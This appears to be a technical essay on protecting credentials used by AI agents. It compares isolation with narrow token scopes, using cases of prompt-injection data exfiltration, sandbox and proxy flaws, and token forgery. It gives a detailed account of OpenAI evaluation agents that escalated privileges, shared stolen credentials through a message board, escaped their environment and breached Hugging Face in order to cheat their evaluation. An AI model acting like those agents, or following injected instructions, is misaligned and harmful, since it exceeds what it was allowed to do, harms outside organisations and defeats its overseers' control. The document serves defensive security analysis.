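Data can also leave through a host that the operator put on the allowlist. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* showed this with the code execution feature in Claude's chat product. By default, the code could contact package registries and a few other hosts, including Anthropic's API, which lets customers upload files to their accounts. An attacker could hide instructions and an API key for the attacker's account in a document. If Claude followed the instructions, it uploaded the user's data to that account, up to 30 megabytes at a time. Claude refused many of the attempts, but the researcher eventually found a version that worked.

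Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope and admitted five days later that this was a mistake. The route was still open in January 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Cowork. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated the problem in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of property documents and a file with invisible instructions. Claude Haiku, a small model, then uploaded a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers to the attacker's account without asking for approval. In a separate test, the larger Claude Opus 4.5 leaked customer records the same way.

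Cowork kept the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, but that didn't prevent the upload, because it used the attacker's key. Anthropic concluded that allowing a host means allowing everything anyone can do there. It added a proxy that passes requests to its API only if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, much as Embrace The Red had proposed. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

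That fix covers one service, and Anthropic could build it easily because it runs the service. A company that allows access to a public code host or cloud storage service has the same problem, because an attacker can open an account there too. Docker warns that its default allowlist includes broad entries such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many Google services unrelated to AI. Guidance from the University of Cambridge recommends keeping each project's allowlist in its repository, where a colleague reviews every new domain, but acknowledges that an agent can still misuse a service on the list.

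The repair agent needs packages from a public registry. The organisation could remove that registry from the allowlist and run an internal mirror that only serves downloads, where an attacker can't open an account. But if the repository is public, the agent's pull request is public too, and injected instructions could make the agent include confidential data in it. The operator can't block pull requests without stopping the agent's work, so software outside the environment has to inspect each one before it goes out.

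Such a leak looks normal in the logs, as does other misuse of an agent's access, and isolation can make monitoring harder. Companies often run security software on employees' computers to detect suspicious activity, but it can't monitor what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs later, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Changing code, packages and build files

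An intruder who can't send anything out may still be able to change files that someone else will run. If a developer shares a folder directly with a Docker sandbox, the agent's edits appear on the host as soon as the agent saves them. Some of those files run automatically. Git runs hook scripts when someone commits or pushes code, and an editor may run tasks from a project's configuration when a developer opens the project. Any malicious code the intruder added to these files then runs outside the sandbox, with the developer's access.

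Docker advises developers to treat an agent's changes like a pull request from an untrusted contributor and review them before use. But reviewers can easily miss changes to Git hooks, because Git's usual list of changes doesn't include them. A developer writing for Docker says he would not have noticed a changed hook, because by then he was checking whether the agent's work succeeded instead of reading each edit. Clone mode helps because the agent can't change the host's files, and its work reaches the host only when the developer fetches it.

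Tampered files can also harm the next person who opens the project. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) showed that configuration files in a repository could make Claude Code run commands and send API keys to an attacker when a user cloned and opened the repository. Anthropic found that in several such cases Claude Code read the files before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the answer before reading them. NVIDIA recommends blocking agents from changing their own configuration files, even with a user's approval. That restriction doesn't protect build scripts and ordinary source code, which a coding agent has to edit, and NVIDIA's guidance leaves the user to deal with manipulated output.

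Review doesn't help if the altered files never appear in the proposed change. Cline, an open-source coding tool, had such a gap from December 2025, when its developers set up Claude to sort new issues on GitHub. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that anyone could give instructions to Claude by opening an issue, and that Claude could run shell commands. The job could read the code and write to issues but couldn't change the code. *Clinejection*, by Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan), who discovered the flaw, notes that the only secret directly exposed was an Anthropic API key.

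However, the sorting job shared a build cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. A build cache stores software components so that later jobs don't have to download them again. An intruder in the sorting job could replace those components with altered ones, which the nightly job would then run with access to its publishing tokens. The intruder therefore didn't need access to the tokens from within the sorting job.

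Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline acted only after he published it on 9 February. It removed the sorting job within 30 minutes. But while replacing its tokens, it deleted the wrong one for npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Eight days later, someone used the remaining token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool whose only change was that it also installed OpenClaw, the agent from Okta's tests. That version was available for about eight hours.

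Khan reproduced the prompt injection in a copy of the repository and found signs that someone had tampered with the real cache between 31 January and 3 February. He could not confirm that the intruder got in through the sorting agent. The incident is therefore good evidence that a job with few permissions can endanger a release, but weaker evidence that an attacker used an AI agent to do it.

### Why build jobs need separate identities

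Cline's nightly job had its own tokens, but they could also publish normal releases. The two registries for its editor extensions tied tokens to the publisher, not to a single extension, and on npm Cline used one package for both kinds of release. Khan recommends publishing nightly versions as a separate package, with credentials that work only for that package. Someone who stole those credentials could then release a malicious nightly version but not change the version most people use. He also recommends that jobs with publishing credentials not use caches, and Cline has since removed caches from those jobs.

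Cline replaced its permanent npm token with a short-lived identity that npm accepts from its release job. An attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, shows why that isn't sufficient. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. According to *CVE-2026-45321*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the attacker first exploited an unsafe workflow for outside contributions and poisoned a build cache. The release job then loaded the poisoned cache, and the attacker took the job's identity token from memory. This attack started with an outside contribution, but a similar one could start in an agent's environment that shares a cache with a release job.

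The malicious packages had valid provenance, which is a signed record of which job published a package and from which source. The record was correct because the attacker used the real release job's identity. Security Boulevard (2026) reports that the job skipped its own publishing step because the tests failed, and that the malware published the packages during testing and cleanup.

The job therefore had permission to publish while doing work that didn't require it. An organisation can avoid this by building and testing in one job and publishing in another, which has its own identity and never runs the project's code or loads its cache. The second job will still publish a malicious package if the first one produces it. Rebuilding the package from reviewed source in a clean environment and comparing the two versions would catch many malicious changes, as long as the source itself is sound.

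Without such a routine, a company has to do the checking after an attack. Cline compared every npm package from the exposure period, file by file, with its source code. Grafana Labs, a software company affected by the malicious TanStack packages, brought in the security firm Mandiant, which found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

### Remaining in the environment until the next task

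An environment that holds no credential may be given one later. In Docker's sandboxes, installed packages and other files persist across restarts until the user deletes the sandbox. If a malicious package is installed during a repair and the operator then reuses the sandbox to process customer data, the package can read that data too.

A restart can also weaken a sandbox's defences. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes a second flaw in Docker Sandboxes, involving ICMP, the protocol used by the "ping" command. Docker blocked ICMP when it created a sandbox's network but didn't restore the block when its background service restarted. A sandbox that survived the restart could then send data out over ICMP, regardless of its allowlist.

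The usual control is to create a new environment for each task and delete it afterwards. That removes everything stored inside, but not what the agent saved elsewhere. Cline's sorting job ran in a temporary environment, but the shared cache remained after that environment was deleted. Docker can also give several sandboxes a shared store of skills, which are instructions and scripts that agents load when needed. The store is read-only by default, but an operator can let a sandbox write to it. Docker warns that a sandbox with write access can influence agents in other sandboxes, including those with read-only access.

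Agents' memories pose the same problem, because an injected instruction saved there, as in Thakker's exercise, can outlive the container. Anthropic expects agents to carry more context between sessions, in stored memories, instruction files and the saved state of scheduled agents. SC Media recommends logging every write to memory as a security event. A log helps an investigator find the instruction later, but the investigator still has to recognise it among ordinary notes.

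### Internal services that ask for no login

Some internal services accept any request that reaches them, because their developers assumed that only trusted programs could connect. A compromised environment on the same network can use them without a credential.

Cline's task board was a service of this kind that ran on developers' computers. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package*, it accepted connections without checking which website had started them. Any site a developer visited could therefore silently connect through the browser, read the agent's chat messages and give instructions to a running agent. Only the developer's computer could reach the service, but the browser on that computer was running code from the websites the developer visited. Anthropic advises developers to treat requests to such local services like requests from the internet.

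A compromised environment can also obtain credentials from an internal service. zabuqasem's *Cracks in the Bedrock* summarises research by Unit 42, a security research team, on the metadata service in AWS's AgentCore. The service did not require a session token, so an attacker who could trick an agent's application into making a web request might obtain cloud credentials from it. This account is second-hand, but it shows why operators need to check what an environment can request as well as which files it contains.

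Operators can block internal addresses by default. Docker's sandboxes can't contact each other directly, and they reach services on the host only through a connection that the network policy controls. Local MCP servers are an exception, because they run on the host with the host's permissions and the agent may call their tools. A task may also need an internal service. If the repair agent's tests use a database with no password, operators have to allow the connection, and an intruder can then read the database too. The lasting solution is to require a login for the service and give the agent an account with access only to test data.

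### Credentials from elsewhere

An intruder can also bring a credential, as the attacks on Claude's file uploads showed, or find one leaked on a public site. AI agents used leaked keys in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The victim may then be an organisation with no connection to the agent's operator.

Narrowing the agent's own tokens doesn't help here, just as it doesn't help with a forgotten key in a repository. An allowlist helps by blocking most of the services where such a key might work. On permitted services, a proxy can reject credentials that the operator didn't issue, as Anthropic's proxy now does for Anthropic's API. The proxy has to recognise a credential to reject it, which is harder if a service accepts keys in several parts of a request. The key's owner can revoke it only after learning that it leaked.

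### What segmentation and isolation can reduce

Segmentation, which means giving each agent, task or system separate credentials, has little effect on an intruder who isn't using those credentials. It helps mainly before and after the compromised environment runs. A harness that fetches code with a token for one repository can't load any others by mistake, and if the release job can publish only one package, tampering with that job endangers only that package.

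Isolation reduces more of these risks, provided it covers name lookups, shared caches and internal addresses as well as files and web traffic.

| What the intruder does | Effect of segmentation | Effect of isolation | What neither prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads task data | Limits what the harness can load | Hides other files on the host | Reading the data the task needs |
| Sends data out | Little | Blocks unlisted hosts and lookups | Leaks in output that the agent is meant to publish |
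| Alters code or packages | Limits which releases a compromised build job can change | Keeps changes away from the host and release jobs | Harmful changes that pass review |
| Stays for the next task | Little | Removes local files if each task gets a new environment | Instructions in memory that the next task has to load |
| Uses a service with no login | None until the service requires a login | Blocks services the task doesn't need | Misuse of a service the task needs |
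| Uses someone else's key | None | Blocks most places where the key would work | Use on a permitted host that can't distinguish accounts |

The risks in the last column come from access that the task requires, so an organisation can reduce them only by changing the task or checking its results. For instance, it could give the agent invented customer records, or have the agent propose a change for someone else to build and publish. Some tasks can't be changed in these ways. An agent investigating a customer's complaint needs that customer's real records, and an intruder in its environment can read them for as long as the investigation lasts.

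## Whether the separation holds in practice

The isolation school promises only that code in the execution environment can use a credential through a proxy but can't get a copy of it. An intruder can still read task data or tamper with packages, because neither requires a copy. The promise held in a small test of one commercial vault. A flaw in Docker Sandboxes undermined it for nearly eleven weeks in autumn 2026, and an attacker could have exploited the flaw without any code escaping the sandbox.

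### Searching for a credential from inside

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a product of their employer. For each outside service, an operator sets up a connector that records the service's address, the secret and the request header that carries it. The agent's code receives only the connector's identifier. When the code sends a request to the service, software outside the sandbox adds the secret.

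The paper defines four properties that such a system should have:

- **Non-observability.** Code in the sandbox can't find the credential in its environment variables, in the headers of requests it prepares, or in the usual files.
- **Origin binding.** The vault adds the credential to requests for the connector's configured address and to no others.
- **No ambient identity.** The sandbox has no cloud identity that code could use in place of the vault.
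- **Centralised lifecycle.** Operators manage connectors in one place, and the sandbox receives descriptions of them but no secret values.

Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, one with a connector for FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the other with a connector for GitHub. They set the expected result of every probe in advance. Some probes contacted echo services, websites that send back whatever request they receive, so the reply would have contained any secret the vault had added to the request.

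| Probe | FRED experiment | GitHub experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | No secret found | No secret found |
| Process environment file, 12 common credential paths, secret mounts | No secret found | Not tested |
| Metadata services of AWS and Google Cloud | Both timed out after six seconds | Not tested |
| Headers of a request prepared by the code | Not tested | No credential visible |
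| Echo services | No credential in any reply | No credential in any reply |
| Unrelated services | No credential sent to either of two | No credential sent to the one tried |
| The connector's own service | Request rejected | Request accepted |

All 16 probes that counted towards the security result came out as expected. The GitHub experiment is the more convincing of the two. Code without a credential got an authenticated answer from GitHub, while the echo services in the same set-up received no secrets. The vault was therefore adding the token to requests for GitHub but not to those for the echo services. If the GitHub request had failed, the echo services might have received no secrets only because the vault never added any.

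The FRED experiment has that weakness. The connector put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address, so FRED rejected the request. Kenney and colleagues count this as a safe failure because nothing leaked, and note that a vault doesn't check whether its operator configured a connector correctly. But they never saw the vault deliver a working FRED key, so the FRED results are weaker evidence for origin binding.

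Tests of two connectors on one platform can show that code can do authenticated work on a real service without being able to find the key in the usual places, so the design is workable, but they can't show how often it fails. Even if the researchers had drawn their probes at random from everything an attacker might try, 16 passes would be compatible with a failure rate of about 17% at the usual 95% confidence level, since (1 − 0.17)¹⁶ ≈ 0.05. Because they chose the probes themselves, even that bound doesn't apply, and the paper rightly reports no confidence interval.

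Kenney and colleagues also didn't test several things a determined attacker would try, namely redirects from a permitted address to another, tokens that a service returns when a login is renewed, and a configured service that has become malicious. They searched for common token formats, so they could have missed a key in an unfamiliar one. They didn't examine who can change a connector's settings either.

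Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score eight threats from 1 to 25, before and after adding the vault. The score for finding a credential in the running environment fell from 20 to 4, but the one for a connector with too much access fell only from 20 to 15, because a vault doesn't narrow what a token permits.

### Three kinds of failure

Published flaws and audits show that the separation can fail in three ways:

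- **The wall is breached.** Code in the environment reaches files, programs or networks that the isolation should have closed off.
- **The proxy is misdirected.** The environment stays closed, but the proxy outside it sends a credential to the wrong place or mishandles one on its way through.
- **A credential was inside all along.** The operator or the platform left a usable secret or identity where the agent's code could reach it.

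These problems need different fixes, because a better virtual machine won't correct a proxy that follows the wrong rule, and even a perfect proxy won't remove a forgotten key.

### A proxy that sent keys to the wrong server

*CVE-2026-136998*, published by the security company Endor Labs on 30 November 2026, describes a misdirected proxy in Docker Sandboxes. Endor Labs researcher Peyton Kennedy found that a third-party kit could obtain a developer's real API key after the developer approved the kit only once.

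Docker asks users to approve the credentials and destination domains in third-party kits. Since version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, it has saved each approval in a record called a binding. But according to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), the proxy checked only whether an approval existed for the service, not which domains the user had approved, and then sent the key to whatever domains the current version of the kit listed.

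Let *A* be the set of domains the developer approved and *K* the set that the current kit names. The proxy should have added the key to a request for host *h* only if

*h* ∈ *A* ∩ *K*

In the affected versions, it added the key if

*h* ∈ *K* and *A* ≠ ∅

As long as nobody changes the kit, *K* and *A* are the same, so both rules give the same result. The flaw therefore had no effect in normal use. A test like the one at Corvic would probably have missed it too, because an echo service that the kit didn't name would have received no key.

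Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a dummy key and a test server on his own machine. He approved a kit that could send an Anthropic key only to Anthropic, then replaced it with a version that named the test server. When he next created a sandbox, Docker didn't ask for approval again, and the proxy delivered the key to the test server in readable form.

This did not require any code to escape from the sandbox. The virtual machine still contained only a placeholder, and the real key was on the host, where Docker intended it to be. The proxy had legitimate access to the key, but it was in effect a confused deputy, because whoever controlled the kit could decide where the proxy sent the key despite having no right to it.

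Other safeguards didn't compensate for the missing check. The network allowlist should have blocked an unfamiliar server, but a new version of the kit could add its own server to that list without a prompt. Deleting the sandbox after each task didn't help either, because the approval persisted. The log recorded an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key to it. An administrator could still have searched the log for unfamiliar hosts, but would have needed some reason to look.

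The flaw affected macOS, Windows and Linux. PCQuest lists 13 integrations that used the same code, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub, but Kennedy tested only Anthropic's. Docker makes stored keys available to every sandbox on a machine by default, so a stolen key would usually have been one that the developer also used for other projects. As of 1 December, nobody had reported an attack or established whether Docker's cloud sandboxes ever had the flaw.

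Kennedy and Docker disagree about how severe the flaw is. Kennedy first scored it 9.3 out of 10, then lowered the score to 8.2 because a developer has to fetch the malicious kit. Under a newer version of the scoring system, he gives it 6.9 and Docker gives it 5.6. Their scores differ because they disagree about whether to count harm to the victim's account at OpenAI, GitHub or another provider. That harm probably should count, because people use the proxy to protect those accounts.

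Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November. The proxy now enforces the approved destinations, with separate lists for API keys and OAuth tokens, so approval for one kind of credential doesn't extend to the other. If both lists are empty, Docker treats the binding as missing. Upgrading doesn't protect a key that has already leaked, so PCQuest advises developers to revoke and replace any that may have been exposed.

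If the invented repair agent's proxy leaks its token, the broad token does far more damage than the narrow one. Kennedy's finding doesn't show how often such leaks happen, but it shows that a widely used kind of proxy can leak tokens without anyone noticing.

### What the proxy's defenders can answer

People who favour isolation can reasonably reply that keeping the key in the sandbox would have been worse. A malicious kit could then have read it on the first run, without needing an update or a flaw in Docker's software. With the proxy, the attacker had to obtain an approval first, and the approval prompt defaulted to "no". Kennedy also confirmed that a third-party kit couldn't pass itself off as one of Docker's built-in agents. Once Docker had corrected the rule, one upgrade protected a developer's keys in every kit.

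This reply is convincing for a developer who would have used the same kits and keys anyway, but less so for one who tried an unfamiliar kit or stored a more powerful key because they trusted Docker's promise that kits couldn't obtain stored keys.

*Docker Sandboxes*, stack.watch's list of published vulnerabilities, includes two more flaws in Docker's proxy from October 2026. In one, two parts of the software compared host names differently, so the sandbox could receive real login tokens that the proxy should have replaced with placeholders. In the other, the proxy let through an extra credential that code in the sandbox had added to a request. Some services might then have treated the request as coming from an attacker's account and saved the user's data there. The earlier theft of files through Claude's upload service also relied on the attacker's own key.

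Docker also had a looser rule for custom secrets, which developers set up for services that its usual method doesn't cover. In the release notes for version 0.51.0, from early November, Docker said it would no longer insert a custom secret unless the developer had listed a destination for it.

A proxy has to recognise the destination, choose the right credential, remove any others and inspect the reply, and a mistake in any of these steps can undo the separation. A credential kept outside the sandbox can still leak if anything in the sandbox, or anyone who supplies its configuration, can influence where the proxy sends the credential, though this doesn't refute the case for isolation.

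Operators can reduce the damage from such mistakes. Docker lets them store a key for one sandbox only, so a kit running in another sandbox can't use it. They can also pin a third-party kit to a version they have reviewed. Vendors can test that the proxy refuses to send the secret when a kit, redirect or connector changes after approval. Kenney and colleagues plan to test policy refusals and redirects for their own vault.

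### Breached walls

The list at stack.watch contains 12 vulnerabilities in Docker Sandboxes published between June and mid-November 2026, before Kennedy's. Their average severity is 6.6 out of 10. Five of them allowed code in a sandbox to affect the host in ways it shouldn't have, though some also needed the user to do something, such as copy a file.

The most severe flaw, scored 9.4, affected macOS. It let code in the sandbox leave the shared folder, read or change other files on the host, and possibly run programs there. Another, scored 8.7, let the sandbox connect to local services on the host that nobody had shared with it. A less severe one let code write to a folder that the operator had attached as read-only.

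Other flaws let agents get around network restrictions but did not give them access to the host. Docker's allowlist did not apply to DNS lookups (see the previous section), and at OpenAI a package service became a way out of a restricted environment. Claude Code's network sandbox, which sends traffic through a proxy with an allowlist, has had similar problems. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, a setting that should have blocked all outgoing traffic instead allowed traffic to any host in one version. Anthropic fixed this in November 2025. The researcher Aonan Guan later found another bypass, which an attacker could have combined with prompt injection to steal data. He says Anthropic patched it without announcing it.

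These network flaws are a reason to keep credentials outside the sandbox. Malicious code that gets past the allowlist can send out anything it can read, including the project's code and any leftover secrets. That also includes the GitHub token if the real one is in the sandbox, but not if the sandbox has only a placeholder and the real token stays in the proxy.

A breach that reaches the host is much worse, because it puts the attacker on the machine that holds the credentials. How exposed they are then depends partly on where they are stored. Docker normally uses the operating system's keychain, which controls which programs may read a secret. But on Linux machines without a running keychain service, such as many servers, Docker automatically saves secrets in an ordinary file, and any process that can read the file can read the secrets. A flaw that only lets an attacker read files would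 expose secrets stored this way, but not necessarily those in a Mac's keychain. The keychain offers less protection if the attacker can run programs as the user.

On a developer's laptop, the host also contains credentials unrelated to the agent, such as SSH keys, cloud keys and browser logins. An attacker who escapes the sandbox could take these too, however narrow the agent's own token is.

Defenders of isolation can reply that an attacker needs a further flaw to escape, while a malicious package in an unprotected environment can read a key immediately. Operators can also move the vault off the machine. Anthropic's hosted service keeps credentials in a separate system, so code that breaks out of a container still hasn't reached the vault. Docker users can come closer to this by keeping a secret in 1Password or AWS Secrets Manager and giving Docker only a reference to it. Docker keeps the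 fetched secret for 55 minutes by default, but users can have it fetch the secret each time it's needed. An attacker with full control of the user's account could still try to fetch the secret in the same way.

After twelve published flaws in Docker's sandbox in a few months, operators should expect a breach at some point, so they need to keep unrelated credentials off the machine and update the software quickly. The number of flaws doesn't show that Docker's sandbox is weaker than others, because a company that investigates and publishes its flaws will have a longer list than one that patches them quietly.

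### Keys that nobody had removed

Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes what turned up when a healthcare technology company searched the machines of its own AI agents. The company ran nine agents on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine. On 11 March 2026 an audit agent searched all nine and reported four severe problems on three of them:

- One machine had a shell start-up file that exported 12 API keys to other programs, including keys for GitHub and Amazon's cloud.
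- On the same machine, any process could read the configuration file containing all the agent's credentials.
- A second machine had the same problem with its configuration file.
- A third machine had a start-up file that exported a key for Amazon's cloud.

The company fixed all four that day, but less severe findings remained open on two of the machines, including a project file with tokens in it. Before removing the keys from the start-up files, the company saved backups, which would still contain the keys unless somebody edited them. Maiti doesn't mention replacing the keys.

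Maiti proposes running a credential proxy in a sidecar, a separate container alongside the agent's. The sidecar adds keys to the agent's requests and limits where they can go, how many can be sent and how much data each can carry. Maiti concludes that this eliminates the whole class of credential exposure, because the agent's container holds no credentials.

That conclusion follows from the design but not from any measurement. The paper's summary describes the architecture as deployed, but a later section calls it the target of a migration. The newest machine image in use still kept credentials in `.env` files that only their owner could read. Those permissions protect the credentials from other users of the machine but not from code that runs under the agent's own account. The paper also refers to a 90-day deployment, yet the first machine image dates from 3 February and the paper from March,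 at most 56 days later.

The paper is therefore useful evidence of how keys accumulate, but not of how well the sidecar works. Its only performance figures on isolation are for gVisor, which separates the container from the host. Maiti puts gVisor's delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for the model to answer. The sidecar would also add some delay.

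The audit agent is an exception because it can log in to all nine machines, and the planned network rules would let it contact Google Cloud's metadata service. Maiti acknowledges that this makes it the most valuable target and suggests replacing it with an ordinary scanner or splitting its powers between two systems. An ordinary scanner seems the better choice, since searching files for known token formats doesn't require a language model.

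### Identities supplied by the platform

A cloud machine's metadata service can give an environment a usable identity even if nobody has put a key in it, so Kenney and colleagues tried to reach both metadata services from Corvic's sandbox. A timeout is a good sign, but they note that it doesn't prove the network is properly isolated.

In AWS's AgentCore, discussed in the previous section, attackers might have obtained cloud credentials from the metadata service, and the code interpreter let data out through DNS. In an environment with both weaknesses, an attacker could steal credentials and send them out without escaping to the host.

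AWS first responded to the DNS finding by changing its documentation, and took further steps later. Accurate documentation helps customers decide what access to give a role, but it does not change roles that customers may already have given broad access because they relied on the earlier promise of complete isolation.

Where a platform requires an identity inside the environment, the operator has to use the other school's methods and narrow the role.

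Platforms can also limit what an exposed credential can do themselves. OpenAI tells developers to give the program that runs an agent's commands an environment key, and warns that code written by the agent can read it. That key can only connect an environment. The application's main key, which can start sessions and manage vaults, stays outside the environment. The token that Pluto Security found in Anthropic's sandboxes was also limited, because the proxy rejected it when it came from a different container.

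Companies that support keeping every credential out of the environment still leave some inside, but they try to make these almost useless to a thief.

Defenders of isolation can fairly cite Maiti's audit as an example of what happens without it. Docker makes a similar case using the s1ngularity attack, in which a poisoned npm package searched developers' machines for `.env` files, SSH keys and tokens, partly by using AI coding agents the victims had already installed. The agents would have found much less in an environment without those files.

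However, this defence works only if operators find every leftover key, and keys end up in start-up files, backups, project folders and metadata services. The probes that Kenney and colleagues used would make a reasonable checklist. A team could run them inside its own environment after each configuration change, using an echo service to check what the proxy adds. These probes would probably have found the exported keys in Maiti's fleet, but they would have found the Docker flaw only if someone had changed an approved kit's destination between two runs.

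## Whether narrow scopes and short lifetimes hold in practice

Identity specialists rely on narrow scopes and short lifetimes to limit the damage from a leaked key. The hardest test of both so far came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. A narrow scope stopped at least one agent, but others kept finding broad credentials nearby and used stolen signing keys to make new tokens whenever they needed them.

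### The credential that OpenAI's agents shared

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, so it had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The agents ran in containers without direct internet access and fetched software from an internal package service. OpenAI had deliberately given many workloads the same credential for this service, according to its technical report on the incident.

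OpenAI's table of events calls the package service credential a reader credential, but agents could also use it to store files. In May, an agent left a note on the service asking for a file it needed. Agents in other runs found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. They did this without exploiting a flaw, and a credential that could only download packages would not have let them leave notes.

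On 26 June, agents used a flaw in how the service renewed tokens to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. One of them then created a user account that would outlast the token. OpenAI discovered the compromise on 5 July, after the service had broken down under the agents' activity. The company took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, over 5 and 6 July, stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads.

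That closed one route, but on 8 July agents used another to reach the internet through the rebuilt service. The next day, the service issued them anonymous tokens valid for a year, which goes against all the advice on lifetimes. Limited permissions still seem to have contained the agents for a while, since OpenAI records that their later attempts to become administrators failed. They succeeded on 13 July, when a further flaw let them run code on the service itself.

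### From one worker to several clusters

Once online, the agents guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions to their tasks. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation.

Hugging Face runs much of its software on Kubernetes, which manages containers on groups of machines called clusters. The agents entered through a worker, a program that processes the datasets users upload. The table lists the main credentials they used from there. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a second-hand account of the intrusion, gives the times for the database password, the 136 keys and the connector. The other times come from OpenAI.

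| Time (UTC) | Credential | Where the agents got it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | 14 user tokens | A public dataset | Write access to those users' accounts |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Production credentials | The worker's environment | Some of Hugging Face's internal and cloud services |
| 11 July, 19:59 | A static database password | The worker's environment | An internal database |
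| 11 July, 20:23 | 136 production keys | A single secret object | Many production systems at once |
| 11 July, 22:43 | A shared connector credential | A secret that the worker's own token could read | Administrator rights beyond the worker |
| 12 July, 09:50 | A forged storage token | Made with stolen signing material | Private files in users' accounts |

The two accounts differ on how much access the connector's shared credential gave. The connector belonged to a tool for managing access to clusters. Intelliway says the credential amounted to administrator privilege across the environment. OpenAI, more cautiously, reports that an agent used it to list about 54 destinations and gained the equivalent of an administrator's access to one cluster, but only for reading its inventory. Agents also started containers in two other connected clusters, and at least one of these containers had control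 over the machine it ran on. In both accounts, a program that processes datasets had access to a secret it didn't need.

According to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one container to having administrative access in several clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports about 17,600 recorded actions over five days, 7,677 of them on 11 July.

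Making the database password expire would have achieved little at that stage. The agents first read the worker's environment at 04:38 and logged in to the database more than 15 hours later, so a password valid for an hour would have expired before they used it. But by 16:07 they could run code on a worker, and could have read the replacement password there.

Preventing the theft or outside use of credentials would have helped more. According to Intelliway, the agents used temporary cloud credentials from addresses outside Hugging Face, and a stolen key let them connect machines to Hugging Face's private network 181 times. OpenAI adds that one of those machines belonged to a customer of a different cloud provider. Following AWS's recommendation to make cloud credentials work only from inside the company's network would have blocked their use from outside. A proxy that kept the keys away from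 the worker would have made both the outside use and the private network connections harder.

The agents also weakened the separation between their own runs. They posted stolen credentials on their message board, and an agent in a separate run used one to read ten protected rows of a private dataset. OpenAI had given each agent its own container, but other agents could still use a bearer token once it was posted. Tokens tied to a private key would have been useless to them unless the agent that posted the token had also posted the key.

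### Where a narrow scope held

In a different branch of the intrusion, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained genuine temporary credentials for the machine a worker ran on. Kubernetes accepted them as the machine's own, and the agent could read the records of that machine and of the worker's group of containers. Kubernetes refused its attempts to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets.

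This is what the identity specialists expect to happen when a credential is stolen. The protection didn't depend on anyone noticing the theft, and the agent's skill at finding flaws didn't help it succeed with a request that the credential didn't cover.

The refusal gave only limited protection, because another agent on a compromised worker instead used the worker's own identity to enter a more privileged container. That agent then gained full control of the machine and read the connector secret shortly before midnight.

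The two agents also ran on different models. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence, carried out most of the intrusion and found the path to the connector. GPT-5.6 Sol ran into the refusal. The research model might have found a way around the refusal too, so a single blocked attempt is limited evidence of how well narrow scopes hold against the most capable agents.

### Why a stolen signing key defeats expiry

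Many short-lived tokens have two parts. The claims, *c*, state whom the token identifies, what it allows and when it expires. The signature, *σ*, proves that the issuer wrote those claims:

*σ* = Sign(*k*, *c*)

Here *k* is the issuer's signing key. A service accepts the token if the signature matches the claims and the expiry time hasn't passed. Changing the expiry time invalidates the signature, so someone who steals a token can't extend it without *k*. With *k*, a thief can write any name, scope and expiry time into *c* and sign the result. Even if each token lasts only a minute, the thief can keep making new ones until the operator replaces the key.

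The agents stole such keys from both companies. With signing material from Hugging Face, they forged a token for its storage service and downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. OpenAI's table lists the token as a read token, so its scope was limited, but this gave little protection because the agents could choose what the token covered.

On 13 July, agents took the key that OpenAI's package service used to sign administrator tokens, and the service accepted the token they forged. Six days later, agents running on a different model in another evaluation found the key material in a part of the service's storage that anyone could read without logging in. They made a new administrator token, which worked because OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft and the same key was still in use. As OpenAI points out, agents that can produce new administrator credentials don't need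 to keep a foothold in the system they attacked.

An intruder without a signing key can sometimes get new tokens by using one credential to request another. *Every credential was a read*, by the identity company Delinea, counts twelve credential steps in Hugging Face's timeline. In ten, the agents read something that was already there. In the other two, they used what they had read to get new tokens, some of which lasted 24 hours. The 24-hour limit matters little if an intruder can keep requesting new tokens.

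To recover, an operator must issue a new signing key and make every service reject the old one, which also invalidates all the legitimate tokens signed with it. Using a separate key for each service reduces the damage, since someone who steals the storage service's key can't use it to produce administrator tokens. An operator can also keep the key in hardware that signs tokens without releasing the key, so that an intruder can't go on making tokens after losing access.

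Short-lived tokens therefore depend on isolation in one respect. Someone has to keep the signing key where the agents' code can't read it.

### From a developer's token to an administrator in three days

A temporary credential can also give lasting access if it opens something more permanent. Let *L*(*c*) be the lifetime of a credential *c*, and let *R*(*c*) be the set of all credentials that someone could obtain by starting with *c*, including *c* itself. The lifetime that matters to the owner is then

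*L*\*(*c*) = max { *L*(*x*) : *x* ∈ *R*(*c*) }
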